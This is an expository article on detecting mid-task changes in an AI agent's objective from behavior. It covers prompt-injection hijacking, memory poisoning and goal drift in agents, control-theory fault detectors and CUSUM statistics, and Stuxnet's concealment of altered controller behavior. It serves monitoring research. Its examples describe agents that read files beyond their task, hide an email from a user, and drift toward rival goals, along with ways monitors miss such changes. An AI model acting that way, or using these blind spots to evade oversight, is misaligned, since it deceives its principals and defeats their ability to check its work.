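# Detecting a mid-task change in an agent's objective from its behavior

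## What it means for an objective to change mid-task, and what a monitor sees

An agent is a system that works toward an objective by repeatedly acting and observing the result. A thermostat does this to hold a set temperature, and an AI agent does it using files, web pages, email and command lines. Someone can replace either system's objective while it is working, and it may pursue the new one just as capably. Detecting such a change from behavior means noticing it in what the agent does, without inspecting the agent's internals. Control engineers have worked on related problems for decades as fault detection. Security researchers took up the question for AI agents once those agents began to read untrusted material while working.

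*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system whose central decision-making part is a large language model that plans, calls tools, acts in an outside environment and adapts to the feedback. The model itself only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into commands, runs them and returns the output to the model. The model uses this output, which can include text inserted by a stranger, to choose its next command.

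*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives an example of an agent's objective changing with few visible signs. A researcher asks an agent on a computing cluster to find out why a job failed in project A. The researcher also belongs to project B, and the agent runs under the researcher's account, so it can open both projects' files. Someone has planted an instruction in the failed job's log, which the agent has to read to diagnose the failure. After reading the log, the agent goes on to read project B's files. This goes beyond the debugging task, but the agent steals no password and exceeds no permission, and the operating system records ordinary activity by a legitimate user. Clusters do not usually store a task's limits in a form that a permission check could use. The paper is a threat analysis without measurements, so the example shows what can happen but not how often it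 does.

The researcher here is the agent's *principal*, the person or organization it works for and that has the authority to set its objective. The *objective*, or goal, is what the agent's actions aim to achieve, regardless of how well they achieve it. A *hijacked agent* is one that an outsider has redirected to a goal its principal did not assign. A *monitor* is a person or program that follows the run and can raise an alarm.

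What the monitor follows is the *trajectory*, the ordered record of the agent's observations and actions in one run. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write it for a single session as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_K, o_K, r)$$

where $x$ is the user's request, each $a$ is an action, each $o$ is the observation that the action brings back, and $r$ is the final response. In the cluster example, $x$ is the request to diagnose the job, $a_1$ might be the command that opens the log, and $o_1$ is the log's text with the planted instruction in it. Yang and colleagues then define the attacker's objective as a function $\psi(\tau)$, which equals 1 if the session's actions and response carry out what the attacker wanted and 0 if they do not. Since $\psi$ needs only the record of the session, anyone who knows what the attacker wanted can check for it without looking inside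 the agent. A monitor in the field does not know what the attacker wanted. And if the attacker wanted the agent to read project B's files, $\psi$ would also equal 1 in a session where the researcher had asked for those files for a perfectly good reason.

### How an objective changes during a run

The planted log entry is a case of *indirect prompt injection*, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads during its task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls the result agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to the way such agents combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input. Its tests pair a legitimate user task with a malicious injected task, and an agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injected task, whether or not it also completes the user's. So the attacker's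 goal need not replace the original one. An agent can read project B's files and still give the researcher a correct diagnosis of the failed job.

Memory lets an injection outlast the session it occurred in. Many agents store notes at the end of one session and retrieve them at the start of the next. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference, asking the agent to forward outgoing invoices to some address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a standing preference and apply it to every later invoice, even when the email is no longer in its context. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, likewise found that a false memory about the user can lie dormant and then steer the agent's actions in a later, unrelated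 conversation. The phrase "mid-task change" doesn't fit that later session well, because the agent pursues the wrong goal from its first step. A monitor that compares the end of the session with its beginning would therefore find no change.

No attacker is needed for *goal drift*, a gradual departure from the assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, describe a coding agent that at first keeps to the files it may modify and by degrees extends its work into forbidden directories. They measured drift in a stock-trading simulation, where the agent had one goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of a portfolio, while messages in its surroundings argued for another, such as profit. All four models they tested drifted to some degree. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the exercise with newer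 models and scored drift at each step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where the $B$ terms are the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, the money in stocks that fit the rival goal, and the whole budget. A fully faithful portfolio scores 0 and a fully converted one scores 1. The newer models stayed close to 0 over 30 steps of pressure. When some of them took over from an older model that had already drifted, though, they continued in its direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held consistently to the assigned goal after such a handover.

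Industrial controllers also have objectives, in a simpler form. A controller measures some quantity, compares it with a *set-point* (the target value) and adjusts a valve or motor to close the gap. An intruder who alters the set-point or the program changes the controller's objective, as the Stuxnet malware did at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The controller then keeps the quantity just as steady as before, but at the wrong value.

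Some changes of objective should not be prevented, because users revise their requests. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, sort these interruptions into additions (a new requirement), revisions (a correction of a mistaken request) and retractions (the removal of a requirement), and by default deliver them to web-browsing agents about 60 percent of the way through a task. In the revision tests, agents that never received the correction kept to the original objective and so almost never satisfied the user's final request. Several parties may also have authority over the objective at once. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, note that an agent's goals can come from users, system policies, supervising software or other agents, and can evolve during a long run.

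An agent may change what it is doing without receiving a new order. In one of Arike and colleagues' settings, the opening instructions are to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. An agent that follows these instructions reverses its trading pattern partway through, even though its assignment has not changed.

### What counts as behavior

A *behavior-only monitor* has access to an agent's actions, tool calls and outputs, their timing, and their effects on the outside world. It has no access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), its internal activations (the values the network computes as it runs), or its private reasoning. A monitor that has a copy of the researcher's request is still behavior-only, because the request did not come from inside the agent.

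How much of the trajectory a monitor sees depends on where it is placed. Software at the agent's interface can record every command and all the text returned. A computing center's accounting system may have only the jobs, the files and the account name, so it would miss the sentence in the log that triggered the agent's change of objective.

Written reasoning is the borderline case, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they act, but outsiders often don't receive the original text. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts any decision text that the agent exposes through its interface as observable, and excludes parameters, hidden states and token probabilities. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, users get a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, never the raw version, and a setting can withhold the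 summary too. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing users only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o3 and o4-mini. It therefore makes sense to treat messages and final replies as behavior, and private reasoning as a further source that only some monitors have.

Outside parties usually cannot read a model's activations. This is true of a company that rents a closed model, the computing center whose machines the agent uses, and a business that receives the agent's emails. Pan and colleagues faced a similar limit in their experiments, where they could not run their main comparison method on Claude because it needs token probabilities. Individual users often see even less. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to read only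 the final response, because the full log of tool calls is too long and intricate for a person to check.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also offers a principled reason to judge goals by behavior. Under this stance, an observer treats a complex system as a rational agent with goals whenever doing so predicts what the system will do, and makes no claim about its inner workings. Arike and colleagues adopt this stance. They chose a trading simulation partly because purchases and sales can be counted, whereas a model's own account of its motives may be false.

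### When the agent is competent under either goal

Most routine monitoring looks for other kinds of trouble, such as programs that crash, commands that fail and agents that get stuck in loops, whose symptoms a monitor can learn to recognize. Pan and colleagues predicted whether web agents' runs were heading for failure using 31 simple measures from the visible record, including repeated actions, loops and execution errors, along with measures of how consistently an agent answers when asked several times for its next step. The combined score is useful for spotting an agent in difficulty, with an AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the model and the set of tasks. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad run above a random good one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

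A hijacked agent may work without errors. The agent that wanders into project B opens the files without a failed command, because the researcher's account allows it, and may then finish its diagnosis on time. The problem is hard because an agent can be competent under both the old goal and the new one (the competence condition), in which case checks for crashes, errors and poor work detect nothing in either phase.

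Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition that put agents in nearly this situation. Its 41 scenarios called for harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, and in most of them an attack succeeded only if the final reply also gave the user no sign of it. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the hijacked assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each of the 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are a poor guide to the danger today, because newer models have replaced many of those tested and the attackers had more information about each task than a real intruder normally would. But the competition did show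 that an agent can serve an outsider's goal and still return work that looks sound.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) points to an earlier benchmark on which agents passed as safe because they lacked the skill to carry out the injected task, even though they had accepted it. More capable agents are better able to complete such tasks, so their hijacked runs will look less like failures.

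### Change, goal and authorization

Three questions about an agent like the one in project A are easy to confuse: whether its behavior has changed, which goal the behavior now serves, and whether someone with the authority to change the goal did so.

The answers can differ from one another. When the trading agent returns from profit to emissions on schedule, its behavior changes sharply but its assignment stays the same. The agent with a poisoned memory pursues the wrong goal throughout the session, so it shows no change. A goal can also change some time before the behavior does, because two goals often call for the same next step. Opening the log is right for diagnosing the job, but also for many other purposes. Arike and colleagues avoided this overlap by building a simulation in which the two goals required mutually exclusive purchases, but goals in ordinary work rarely conflict so clearly.

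Even when a monitor knows an agent's objective, it must still determine whether that objective is authorized. Siu and colleagues separate this question from whether each action serves the objective. An action that serves an unauthorized objective still passes the second check, so passing doesn't show that the action is authorized. For example, opening project B's files passes if the agent's objective has become to read them.

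One author wrote a plausible innocent reason for each of the 45 injected tasks in two agent-security benchmarks, to show how little an action reveals by itself. For instance, adding an outsider to a software project as its owner could be an attack, or the outsider could be the new technical lead. The exercise shows that innocent explanations exist, but not how likely they are in a given run. A monitor also often has more evidence than a single action. If the researcher had written, halfway through, that a similar job ran without trouble in project B and that the agent should compare the two, the agent would have opened the same files with the same commands. The difference would be the researcher's message, which a monitor can use only if its record includes who sent the agent what.

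## How fault detectors work and why a changed set-point can pass them

Control engineers monitor machines from the outside, much as a computing center monitors an agent. They look for signs of trouble in the commands a controller sends and the measurements that come back. The system under control, such as a heated room or a water tank, is called the *plant*. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Varga, 2019) defines a fault as a departure from the plant's normal behavior caused by an unexpected event, such as a broken component or an interrupted supply. Varga regards the theory for plants described by linear equations as essentially complete, so engineers know quite precisely which events their detectors respond to, and a change of objective is usually not among them.

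### From measurements to an alarm

A model-based detector starts from equations for normal operation. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use the standard linear model, which in common notation is

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + v_k .$$

Here $x_k$ is the plant's state at step $k$ (for instance, the true temperature of a room), $u_k$ is the command, and $y_k$ contains the measurements. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ describes how the command changes it, and $C$ describes which parts of it the sensors pick up. $w_k$ is random noise in the plant, and $v_k$ is random noise in the sensors.

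Nobody can read the state directly, so engineers run an *observer* alongside the plant. This is a copy of the model that receives the same commands and measurements as they occur and estimates the state from them:

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + B u_k + L\,(y_k - C\hat{x}_k).$$

At every step, the observer predicts the measurement as $C\hat{x}_k$. The *residual*, $r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_k$, is the actual measurement minus this prediction. The matrix $L$ determines how strongly the observer corrects its estimate in response to the residual. A Kalman filter, the usual choice of observer, sets $L$ to minimize the average estimation error given the noise.

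Subtracting the observer's equation from the plant's gives the equation for the estimation error $e_k = x_k - \hat{x}_k$:

$$e_{k+1} = (A - LC)\,e_k + w_k - L v_k, \qquad r_k = C e_k + v_k .$$

The command $u_k$ has dropped out because it enters the plant and the observer through the same term, $B u_k$, which the subtraction removes. Designers want this, since a detector that raised an alarm every time the heater came on would be useless. Varga points out that a designer can always remove the command's influence on the residual completely, and makes its removal a condition of every fault-detection problem in the overview. The cancellation doesn't depend on a particular kind of noise. In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) assume only that the noise stays within known bounds, and their error equation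 also contains no command.

During normal operation the residual averages zero, and its covariance (its typical spread, including how the measurements vary together) is $\Sigma = CPC^\top + R$, where $P$ is the covariance of the estimation error and $R$ that of the sensor noise. The detector needs $\Sigma$ because a residual of half a degree is alarming from a precise thermometer and unremarkable from a cheap one. It combines all the measurements at a given step into a single number,

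$$z_k = r_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} r_k .$$

If the noise is Gaussian, $z_k$ follows a chi-square distribution with a mean equal to the number of measurements $m$ and a variance of $2m$. The detector raises an alarm when $z_k$ exceeds a threshold, and the threshold determines the false-alarm rate. *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) uses a threshold of 5.99 for a plant with two measurements, which gives one false alarm every 20 steps on average. Raising the threshold to 9.21 would cut this to one in 100, but the detector would miss more small faults.

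Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo proved in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) that, in the idealized case of no noise and a known starting state, their filter's residual stays at zero if and only if no unknown input is acting on the plant or its sensors. The proof covers only attacks that are detectable in principle. An unknown input could be a leak, a jammed valve or a falsified reading. A command that the controller sends and the observer also receives is a known input, even if it was sent for a bad reason.

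### Finding the part that failed

An engineer can't tell from an alarm alone which part to repair. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) describes one solution, which is to run several observers at once, each built so that its residual responds to every fault except one. When a part fails, every residual crosses its threshold except the one built not to respond to that fault, so the engineer can identify which part failed.

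In a room with a heater and two thermometers, an engineer can compare the thermometers' readings with each other, and can compare each reading with the temperature that the heater's commands should have produced. In the table below, 1 means that a fault disturbs the comparison and 0 means that it does not.

| Comparison | Heater fails | Thermometer 1 fails | Thermometer 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
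| Thermometer 1 against thermometer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thermometer 1 against the prediction | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermometer 2 against the prediction | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A weak heater cools both thermometers equally, so they still agree with each other but not with the prediction. Varga calls such a table a structure matrix and each column the *signature* of a fault. An engineer can identify a fault only if its signature differs from all the others. With a single thermometer, the only available comparison would respond to both heater and thermometer faults, so the engineer would know that something had failed but not what. Varga shows that sorting out any combination of simultaneous faults generally requires at least as many measurements as there are possible faults and unknown disturbances combined.

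### A thermostat with a new target

Now suppose that nothing in the room is broken, but someone moves the thermostat's set-point from 20 to 25 degrees. Some illustrative numbers make it easy to follow what the detector does. Let the temperature outside be 10 degrees, let the room lose 1 percent of the difference between inside and outside every minute, and let each kilowatt of heating add 0.05 degrees a minute:

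$$T_{k+1} = T_k - 0.01\,(T_k - 10) + 0.05\,u_k .$$

At 20 degrees the room loses 0.10 degrees a minute, and a heater running at 2 kilowatts makes up the loss. When the set-point jumps to 25, the thermostat turns the heater up to its maximum, say 5 kilowatts. Over the next minute the room gains 0.25 degrees from the heater and loses 0.10, so it warms to 20.15. The observer receives the same 5-kilowatt command and also predicts 20.15. If the thermometer's noise is about 0.1 degrees, the residual is about 0.1 degrees, as it was before. The room reaches 25 degrees after about 40 minutes, and the heater drops back to 3 kilowatts. The observer's estimate follows the true temperature throughout, so the set-point change does not trigger an alarm.

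A failing heater sets off the detector even when the room stays at the right temperature, whereas the changed set-point made the room 5 degrees too warm without setting it off. Suppose the set-point stays at 20 degrees but the heater loses half its power. The thermostat compensates by commanding 4 kilowatts, of which the heater delivers 2, and the room stays at 20 degrees. The observer, however, predicts the warming that 4 kilowatts would produce. If it corrects its estimate by a fifth of the residual each minute, the residual settles at almost half a degree below zero. That is between four and five times its normal spread, so the detector raises an alarm.

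Both results are correct, given what the residual measures. It tests whether the plant obeys its dynamics under the commands it receives, and the target plays no part in those dynamics. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, write the whole loop as two equations, which in simplified notation are

$$y = G u + d, \qquad u = K y + s .$$

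The left-hand equation is the plant, which turns commands into measurements with some uncertainty $d$. The right-hand equation is the controller, which uses a reference signal $s$, the set-point, to turn measurements into commands. The residual checks the plant equation, but $s$ appears only in the controller equation. A changed set-point would therefore have the signature 0, 0, 0 in the table of faults, the same as a healthy room.

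A simple temperature limit, such as an alarm that the owner sets to sound above 24 degrees, would catch the change. The limit works because someone who knew what the room was for chose it, but it would not catch a new set-point inside the permitted range.

A changed set-point can also trip a residual detector by accident. In *SoK*, a survey of resilience in such systems, Bulusu (2025) notes that real noise is rarely Gaussian and that real plants are nonlinear and change over time. An observer fitted to a room at 20 degrees may predict poorly at 25, perhaps because the owner opens a window when it gets hot. The residual then grows only because the model doesn't fit the new conditions, and it would grow just as much if the owner had chosen 25 degrees.

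Tests on industrial data show how far conditions can stray from a model. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined five published detectors on recordings from three industrial testbeds. They scored the residuals with half of the statistic $z_k$ above, after subtracting the normal average, and set the threshold so that 1 percent of the normal training data would exceed it. On SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, four of the five detectors then flagged 78 to 80 percent of the *normal* moments in the later test recording, so the nominal 1 percent was a very poor guide to their false-alarm rate. The fifth flagged 1.3 percent. Equipment, control settings and operating regimes can all change between training and later operation, and the measurement does not identify which of these was responsible, so the result can't be attributed to new set-points in particular.

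Detectors can keep relearning what is normal, but this can make them worse at detecting attacks. Shi and colleagues tried refitting the reference every hour on the preceding 12 hours of data, pausing whenever alarms became unusually frequent. They tested this on 15 combinations of detector and testbed. In the eight where residuals had not stayed persistently high, refitting made every detector worse at separating attacks from normal operation. The one detector that had performed well on SWaT fell from an AUROC of 0.89 to about 0.52, close to chance. Refitting improved four of the other seven. Even with the pauses, data from a long attack can enter the window, and the detector then learns to treat the attack as normal. A monitor that adapts to each legitimate change of set-point could adapt to a hijacked one in the same way.

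### Checking the controller as well as the plant

If the target appears only in the controller's equation, a detector could check that equation too. Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* by adding a detector, with its own copy of the controller, at the plant. This detector uses the measurements to predict the command the controller should send, and compares it with the command that arrives. In their simulations of a small unmanned aircraft, a fault in the aircraft set off only the ordinary residual detector, while an attack on the signals between controller and aircraft set off only the added one. Li and colleagues likewise report that a residual on the commands detects attacks better than one on the measurements.

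To predict the command, the added detector must know the reference signal. Xue and colleagues say that equipment at the plant generally cannot obtain this signal in real time, so they confine their work to references that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. In the thermostat example, a controller copy with the old set-point of 20 predicts 2 kilowatts, receives 5, and raises an alarm. A copy that reads the current set-point from the thermostat predicts 5 kilowatts and raises no alarm, whoever changed the setting. The check is therefore useful only if the detector gets the correct set-point from a source the intruder can't alter. That source must also be updated whenever the owner picks a new temperature, or the owner's change will set off the alarm too.

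### Deciding over time

The chi-square test judges each step separately and then forgets it. A small but lasting change may never push a single residual over the threshold, although a long run of slightly raised residuals would be good evidence that something had changed. Engineers handle this with a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum), which monitors for AI agents have since adopted. Murguia and Ruths define it as

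$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + z_k - b),$$

with an alarm and a restart from zero when $S_k$ passes a threshold $\tau$. The bias $b$ has to be larger than the normal average of $z_k$, or the sum would climb to the threshold without any fault. Suppose $z_k$ normally averages 1, the bias is 2 and the threshold is 10. In normal operation the sum keeps falling back to zero. If a fault raises the average to 3, the sum grows by about 1 per step and triggers an alarm after about ten steps. A single value of 3 would prove nothing, because with one sensor a value at least that high turns up about once in every 12 normal steps.

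A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a longer wait for real ones. The mathematician Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a career retrospective, recount that much of Lorden's own early work on detecting changes came out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden asked which rule has the smallest worst-case delay among all rules whose average time between false alarms is at least $\gamma$ steps. The answer is a CUSUM that adds up log-likelihood ratios,

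$$\Lambda_n = \max\left(0,\; \Lambda_{n-1} + \log\frac{p_1(X_n)}{p_0(X_n)}\right),$$

where $X_n$ is the observation at step $n$, $p_0$ is the distribution of observations before the change and $p_1$ the distribution after it. An observation that is more likely after the change than before raises the sum, and one that is less likely lowers it. Lorden proved that this rule is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, and George Moustakides showed in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any false-alarm level.

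The rule's delay follows a simple law, which *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) states as

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}, \qquad D(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \int p_1(x)\,\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\,dx .$$

The quantity $D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how fast the observations distinguish the new distribution from the old. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains that each observation after the change supplies $D$ nats of evidence on average (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). To keep false alarms $\gamma$ steps apart, the monitor has to collect about $\log \gamma$ nats before it raises an alarm, which takes about $(\log \gamma)/D$ steps.

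Suppose a monitor reads one number per step, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the change shifts the average by $\delta$. The log-likelihood ratio is then $\delta x - \delta^2/2$, and its average after the change is the KL divergence, $\delta^2/2$. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, detection requires about 9.2 nats. A shift of one standard deviation supplies 0.5 nats per step, so the law gives a delay of about 18 steps. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation supplies only 0.005 nats per step, so the delay is about 1,800 steps. A stricter false-alarm limit adds far less delay than a smaller shift does. For the shift of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five steps.

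These figures are approximate, because the law holds exactly only as false alarms become infinitely rare, and it converges slowly for small shifts. For Gaussian data, a calculation that keeps the smaller terms gives delays closer to 15 and 600 steps, so the small shift still takes about 40 times as long to detect.

The law also assumes that the distribution of the data after the change is known. An engineer may have a fair idea of it for a worn bearing. For an attack, Murguia and Ruths point out, the distribution is unknown and the attacker can vary it at will, so their CUSUM adds up the general-purpose statistic $z_k$ instead of a likelihood ratio. In *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020) consider the essential difference between an attack and a fault to be that someone designed the attack to be hard to detect.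 A wrong guess about the change can delay detection. In the Gaussian example, a CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation would need roughly 2,800 steps to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, against about 600 for one tuned to the smaller shift.

Fault detection depends as much on what the monitor observes as on how it adds up the evidence. When the thermostat's set-point moves to 25 degrees, the distribution of the residual doesn't change. The KL divergence is therefore zero for a monitor that sees only the residual, and waiting longer doesn't help. A monitor that reads the thermometer would detect the change almost at once, because the reading shifts by 50 times the sensor noise. But it would also raise an alarm when the owner turned the heating down for the night. The statistics of change detection are sound in both cases, but they don't determine which quantity a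 monitor should watch to detect a new objective.

### How close a real detector comes

Itkin measured how far a working detector's delay is from the minimum given by Lorden's law. The detector looks for the point at which a language model that has been faithful to its source material starts to make things up, which is a change partway through the output but not a change of goal. It reads the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes 33 features for each. Some of these come from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, so the detector isn't strictly a behavior-only monitor. Itkin estimated the KL divergence of these features at about 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, Lorden's law then gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens.

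The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the missed onsets, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A classical CUSUM with Gaussian distributions fitted to the features took 41 tokens even for the onsets it caught. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the scores that the detectors add up. With any score other than the true log-likelihood ratio, evidence accumulates at a slower rate than $D$, and with the learned score it accumulated at only 1/4.5 of $D$.

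The minimum of 1.3 tokens may be off because the estimate of 3.5 nats behind it comes from a Gaussian model that treats the features as independent. Itkin blames the same model for the classical CUSUM's poor performance. If the model misdescribes the features, the true divergence could be quite different, and so could the gap. The low catch rate doesn't depend on that estimate, and it is more discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a run soon after it goes wrong.

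### How many alarms are real

Lorden's law uses the rate of false alarms per step, but an operator usually has to deal with the rate per run. Itkin's texts are about 120 tokens long, so to keep false alarms to 1 percent of texts, a detector can misfire on only about one token in 10,000. Similarly, if an agent's runs last 100 steps and its monitor gives one false alarm per 10,000 steps, about 1 percent of normal runs will trigger an alarm. Run length also limits how much evidence a monitor can collect. If an attacker redirects the agent halfway through a 100-step run, the monitor has 50 steps left, which is enough to detect the large Gaussian shift above but nearly always too few to detect the small one.

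When hijackings are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 1 percent per run. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is hijacked and that the monitor detects 90 percent of hijackings. In 100,000 runs, it would flag 90 of the 100 hijacked runs and 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. Only about 8 percent of those 1,089 alarms would be real. Detecting every hijacking would raise that share only to about 9 percent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent.

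The share of alarms that are real rises quickly as hijackings become more common, and would be nearly half if 1 run in 100 were hijacked. An 8 percent hit rate can also be acceptable if checking an alarm takes a minute and a missed hijacking could empty a bank account, but it is much less acceptable if every alarm halts a chemical plant.

This arithmetic leaves out legitimate changes of goal, such as a user revising a request or an owner adjusting a thermostat. If users make such changes in 5 percent of the 100,000 runs, and the monitor detects them as reliably as hijackings, they add 4,500 alarms. The share of alarms that point to a hijacking then drops from 8 percent to 1.6 percent. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because in those 4,500 runs the monitor has correctly detected a change of goal.

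## What monitors could and could not see during the Stuxnet attack

The detector in the thermostat example received true readings from the room, but the operators of Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, could not rely on theirs. Between about 2007 and 2010, Stuxnet targeted the plant. This malware was designed to take over industrial controllers and make them damage the machines they ran, while the control room kept receiving normal-looking data. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has publicly admitted responsibility.

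*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the malware's code and from footage of the plant on Iranian television. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended but much weaker evidence of what happened, because no public information shows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Most of what analysts know about Stuxnet's two attack routines is what each would do on an infected controller.

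### A plant used to breakage

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin at about 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At the time, each *cascade* consisted of 164 centrifuges piped together in 15 stages. The centrifuges were IR-1s, an obsolete design that Iran never got to run reliably. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who put the failure rate at up to 10 percent a year. At 10 percent, a cascade loses about 16 centrifuges a year, or one or two a month.

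Iran kept the plant going with a protection system that tolerated these failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves isolated it, and engineers could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. If isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure there, an exhaust valve released the excess. The control-room screen showed each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot. Two grey dots are visible in an official press photograph of the Iranian president's visit in 2008, and Langner thinks operators would have found them unremarkable. Grey dots therefore alerted operators to centrifuge trouble, but they appeared so often in normal operation that they were poor evidence of an attack.

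### The pressure routine

The older of the two routines attacked the protection system. According to *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, the routine first waited about 30 days, until enrichment had reached a steady state. It then took 21 snapshots of the sensor values, one second apart, and played them back in a loop while it closed valves on most of the centrifuges. Gas kept flowing into the cascade but could no longer leave, so the pressure rose.

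The recorded values went to the plant's own control program and from there to the operators' screens and any alarm software. According to Langner, the control program kept running throughout, reading the recorded values and calculating its usual commands, but the commands no longer reached the valves. A monitor that judged this program by its responses would have found nothing wrong, because the program was still pursuing its assigned objective, though with readings that could be up to two hours old.

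A residual detector given the same data would probably have found nothing either, because the recording came from the real plant in steady operation and so would match a model of steady operation. Control theorists have worked out when such a replay defeats a residual detector. The command check that Xue and colleagues propose would have needed to read the pressure and the valve commands at the equipment, because the data inside the controller was consistent with itself.

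Each stage also had its own small pressure controller, a seemingly more independent safeguard that opened the exhaust valve when the pressure rose above a set-point. But the main controller could reconfigure these units. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that the attack code changed their calibration so that they registered any pressure as normal. If so, they still had the correct set-point but measured the pressure falsely, unlike the thermostat that someone turned up to 25 degrees, which had the wrong target. The pressure controllers would have given no protection because the main controller determined how they read their sensors.

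Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues found that the code waited until the pressure reached about five times its normal level or a time limit passed. They write that this pressure could seriously damage the equipment and even turn the gas solid. Langner points instead to how closely the code tracked the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, apparently so that it could stop before destroying them. On this reading, the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. Destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led Iranian engineers to the cause fairly easily. This reading fits better with the attackers' efforts to hide, which Langner estimates accounted for well over half of Stuxnet's development cost. Nobody has established whether the pressure routine ever worked as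 intended.

### The rotor-speed routine

In 2009 the attackers turned to a different set of controllers, which governed the speed of the rotors. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* gives the schedule. After monitoring about 13 days of normal operation, the code commanded the rotors to speed up from their normal speed to 84,600 rpm, in a 15-minute run. About 27 days later it commanded them to slow to 120 rpm and speed back up, in a 50-minute run. It then alternated between the two, with about 27 days between runs. The higher speed strains the rotor walls. Slowing down is also dangerous, because a rotor vibrates at certain critical speeds and can break each time it passes through one.

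The rest of the time, the controllers operated normally. The two runs add up to 65 minutes in every 54 days, so someone who measured the true rotor speed at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of catching the attack.

This routine resembles the changed set-point much more closely than the pressure routine does. The motor drives ran at their new target speed, so a residual detector would have raised no alarm even with true readings. A simple speed limit would have caught the first run, since 84,600 rpm is a third above normal, but only if it used the true speed. The drives had their own warnings and safety controls for such changes, but Albright and colleagues report that the attack commands switched these off.

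Any speed display in the plant would have stayed at its normal value. Langner explains that the attack code, while running, suspended the regular control program. That program normally copied the current speeds from the drives into the controller's memory, where monitoring software reads them. With the program suspended, the memory kept the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so an operator would expect the reading not to change. Gas pressure does vary, which is presumably why the earlier routine needed a recording.

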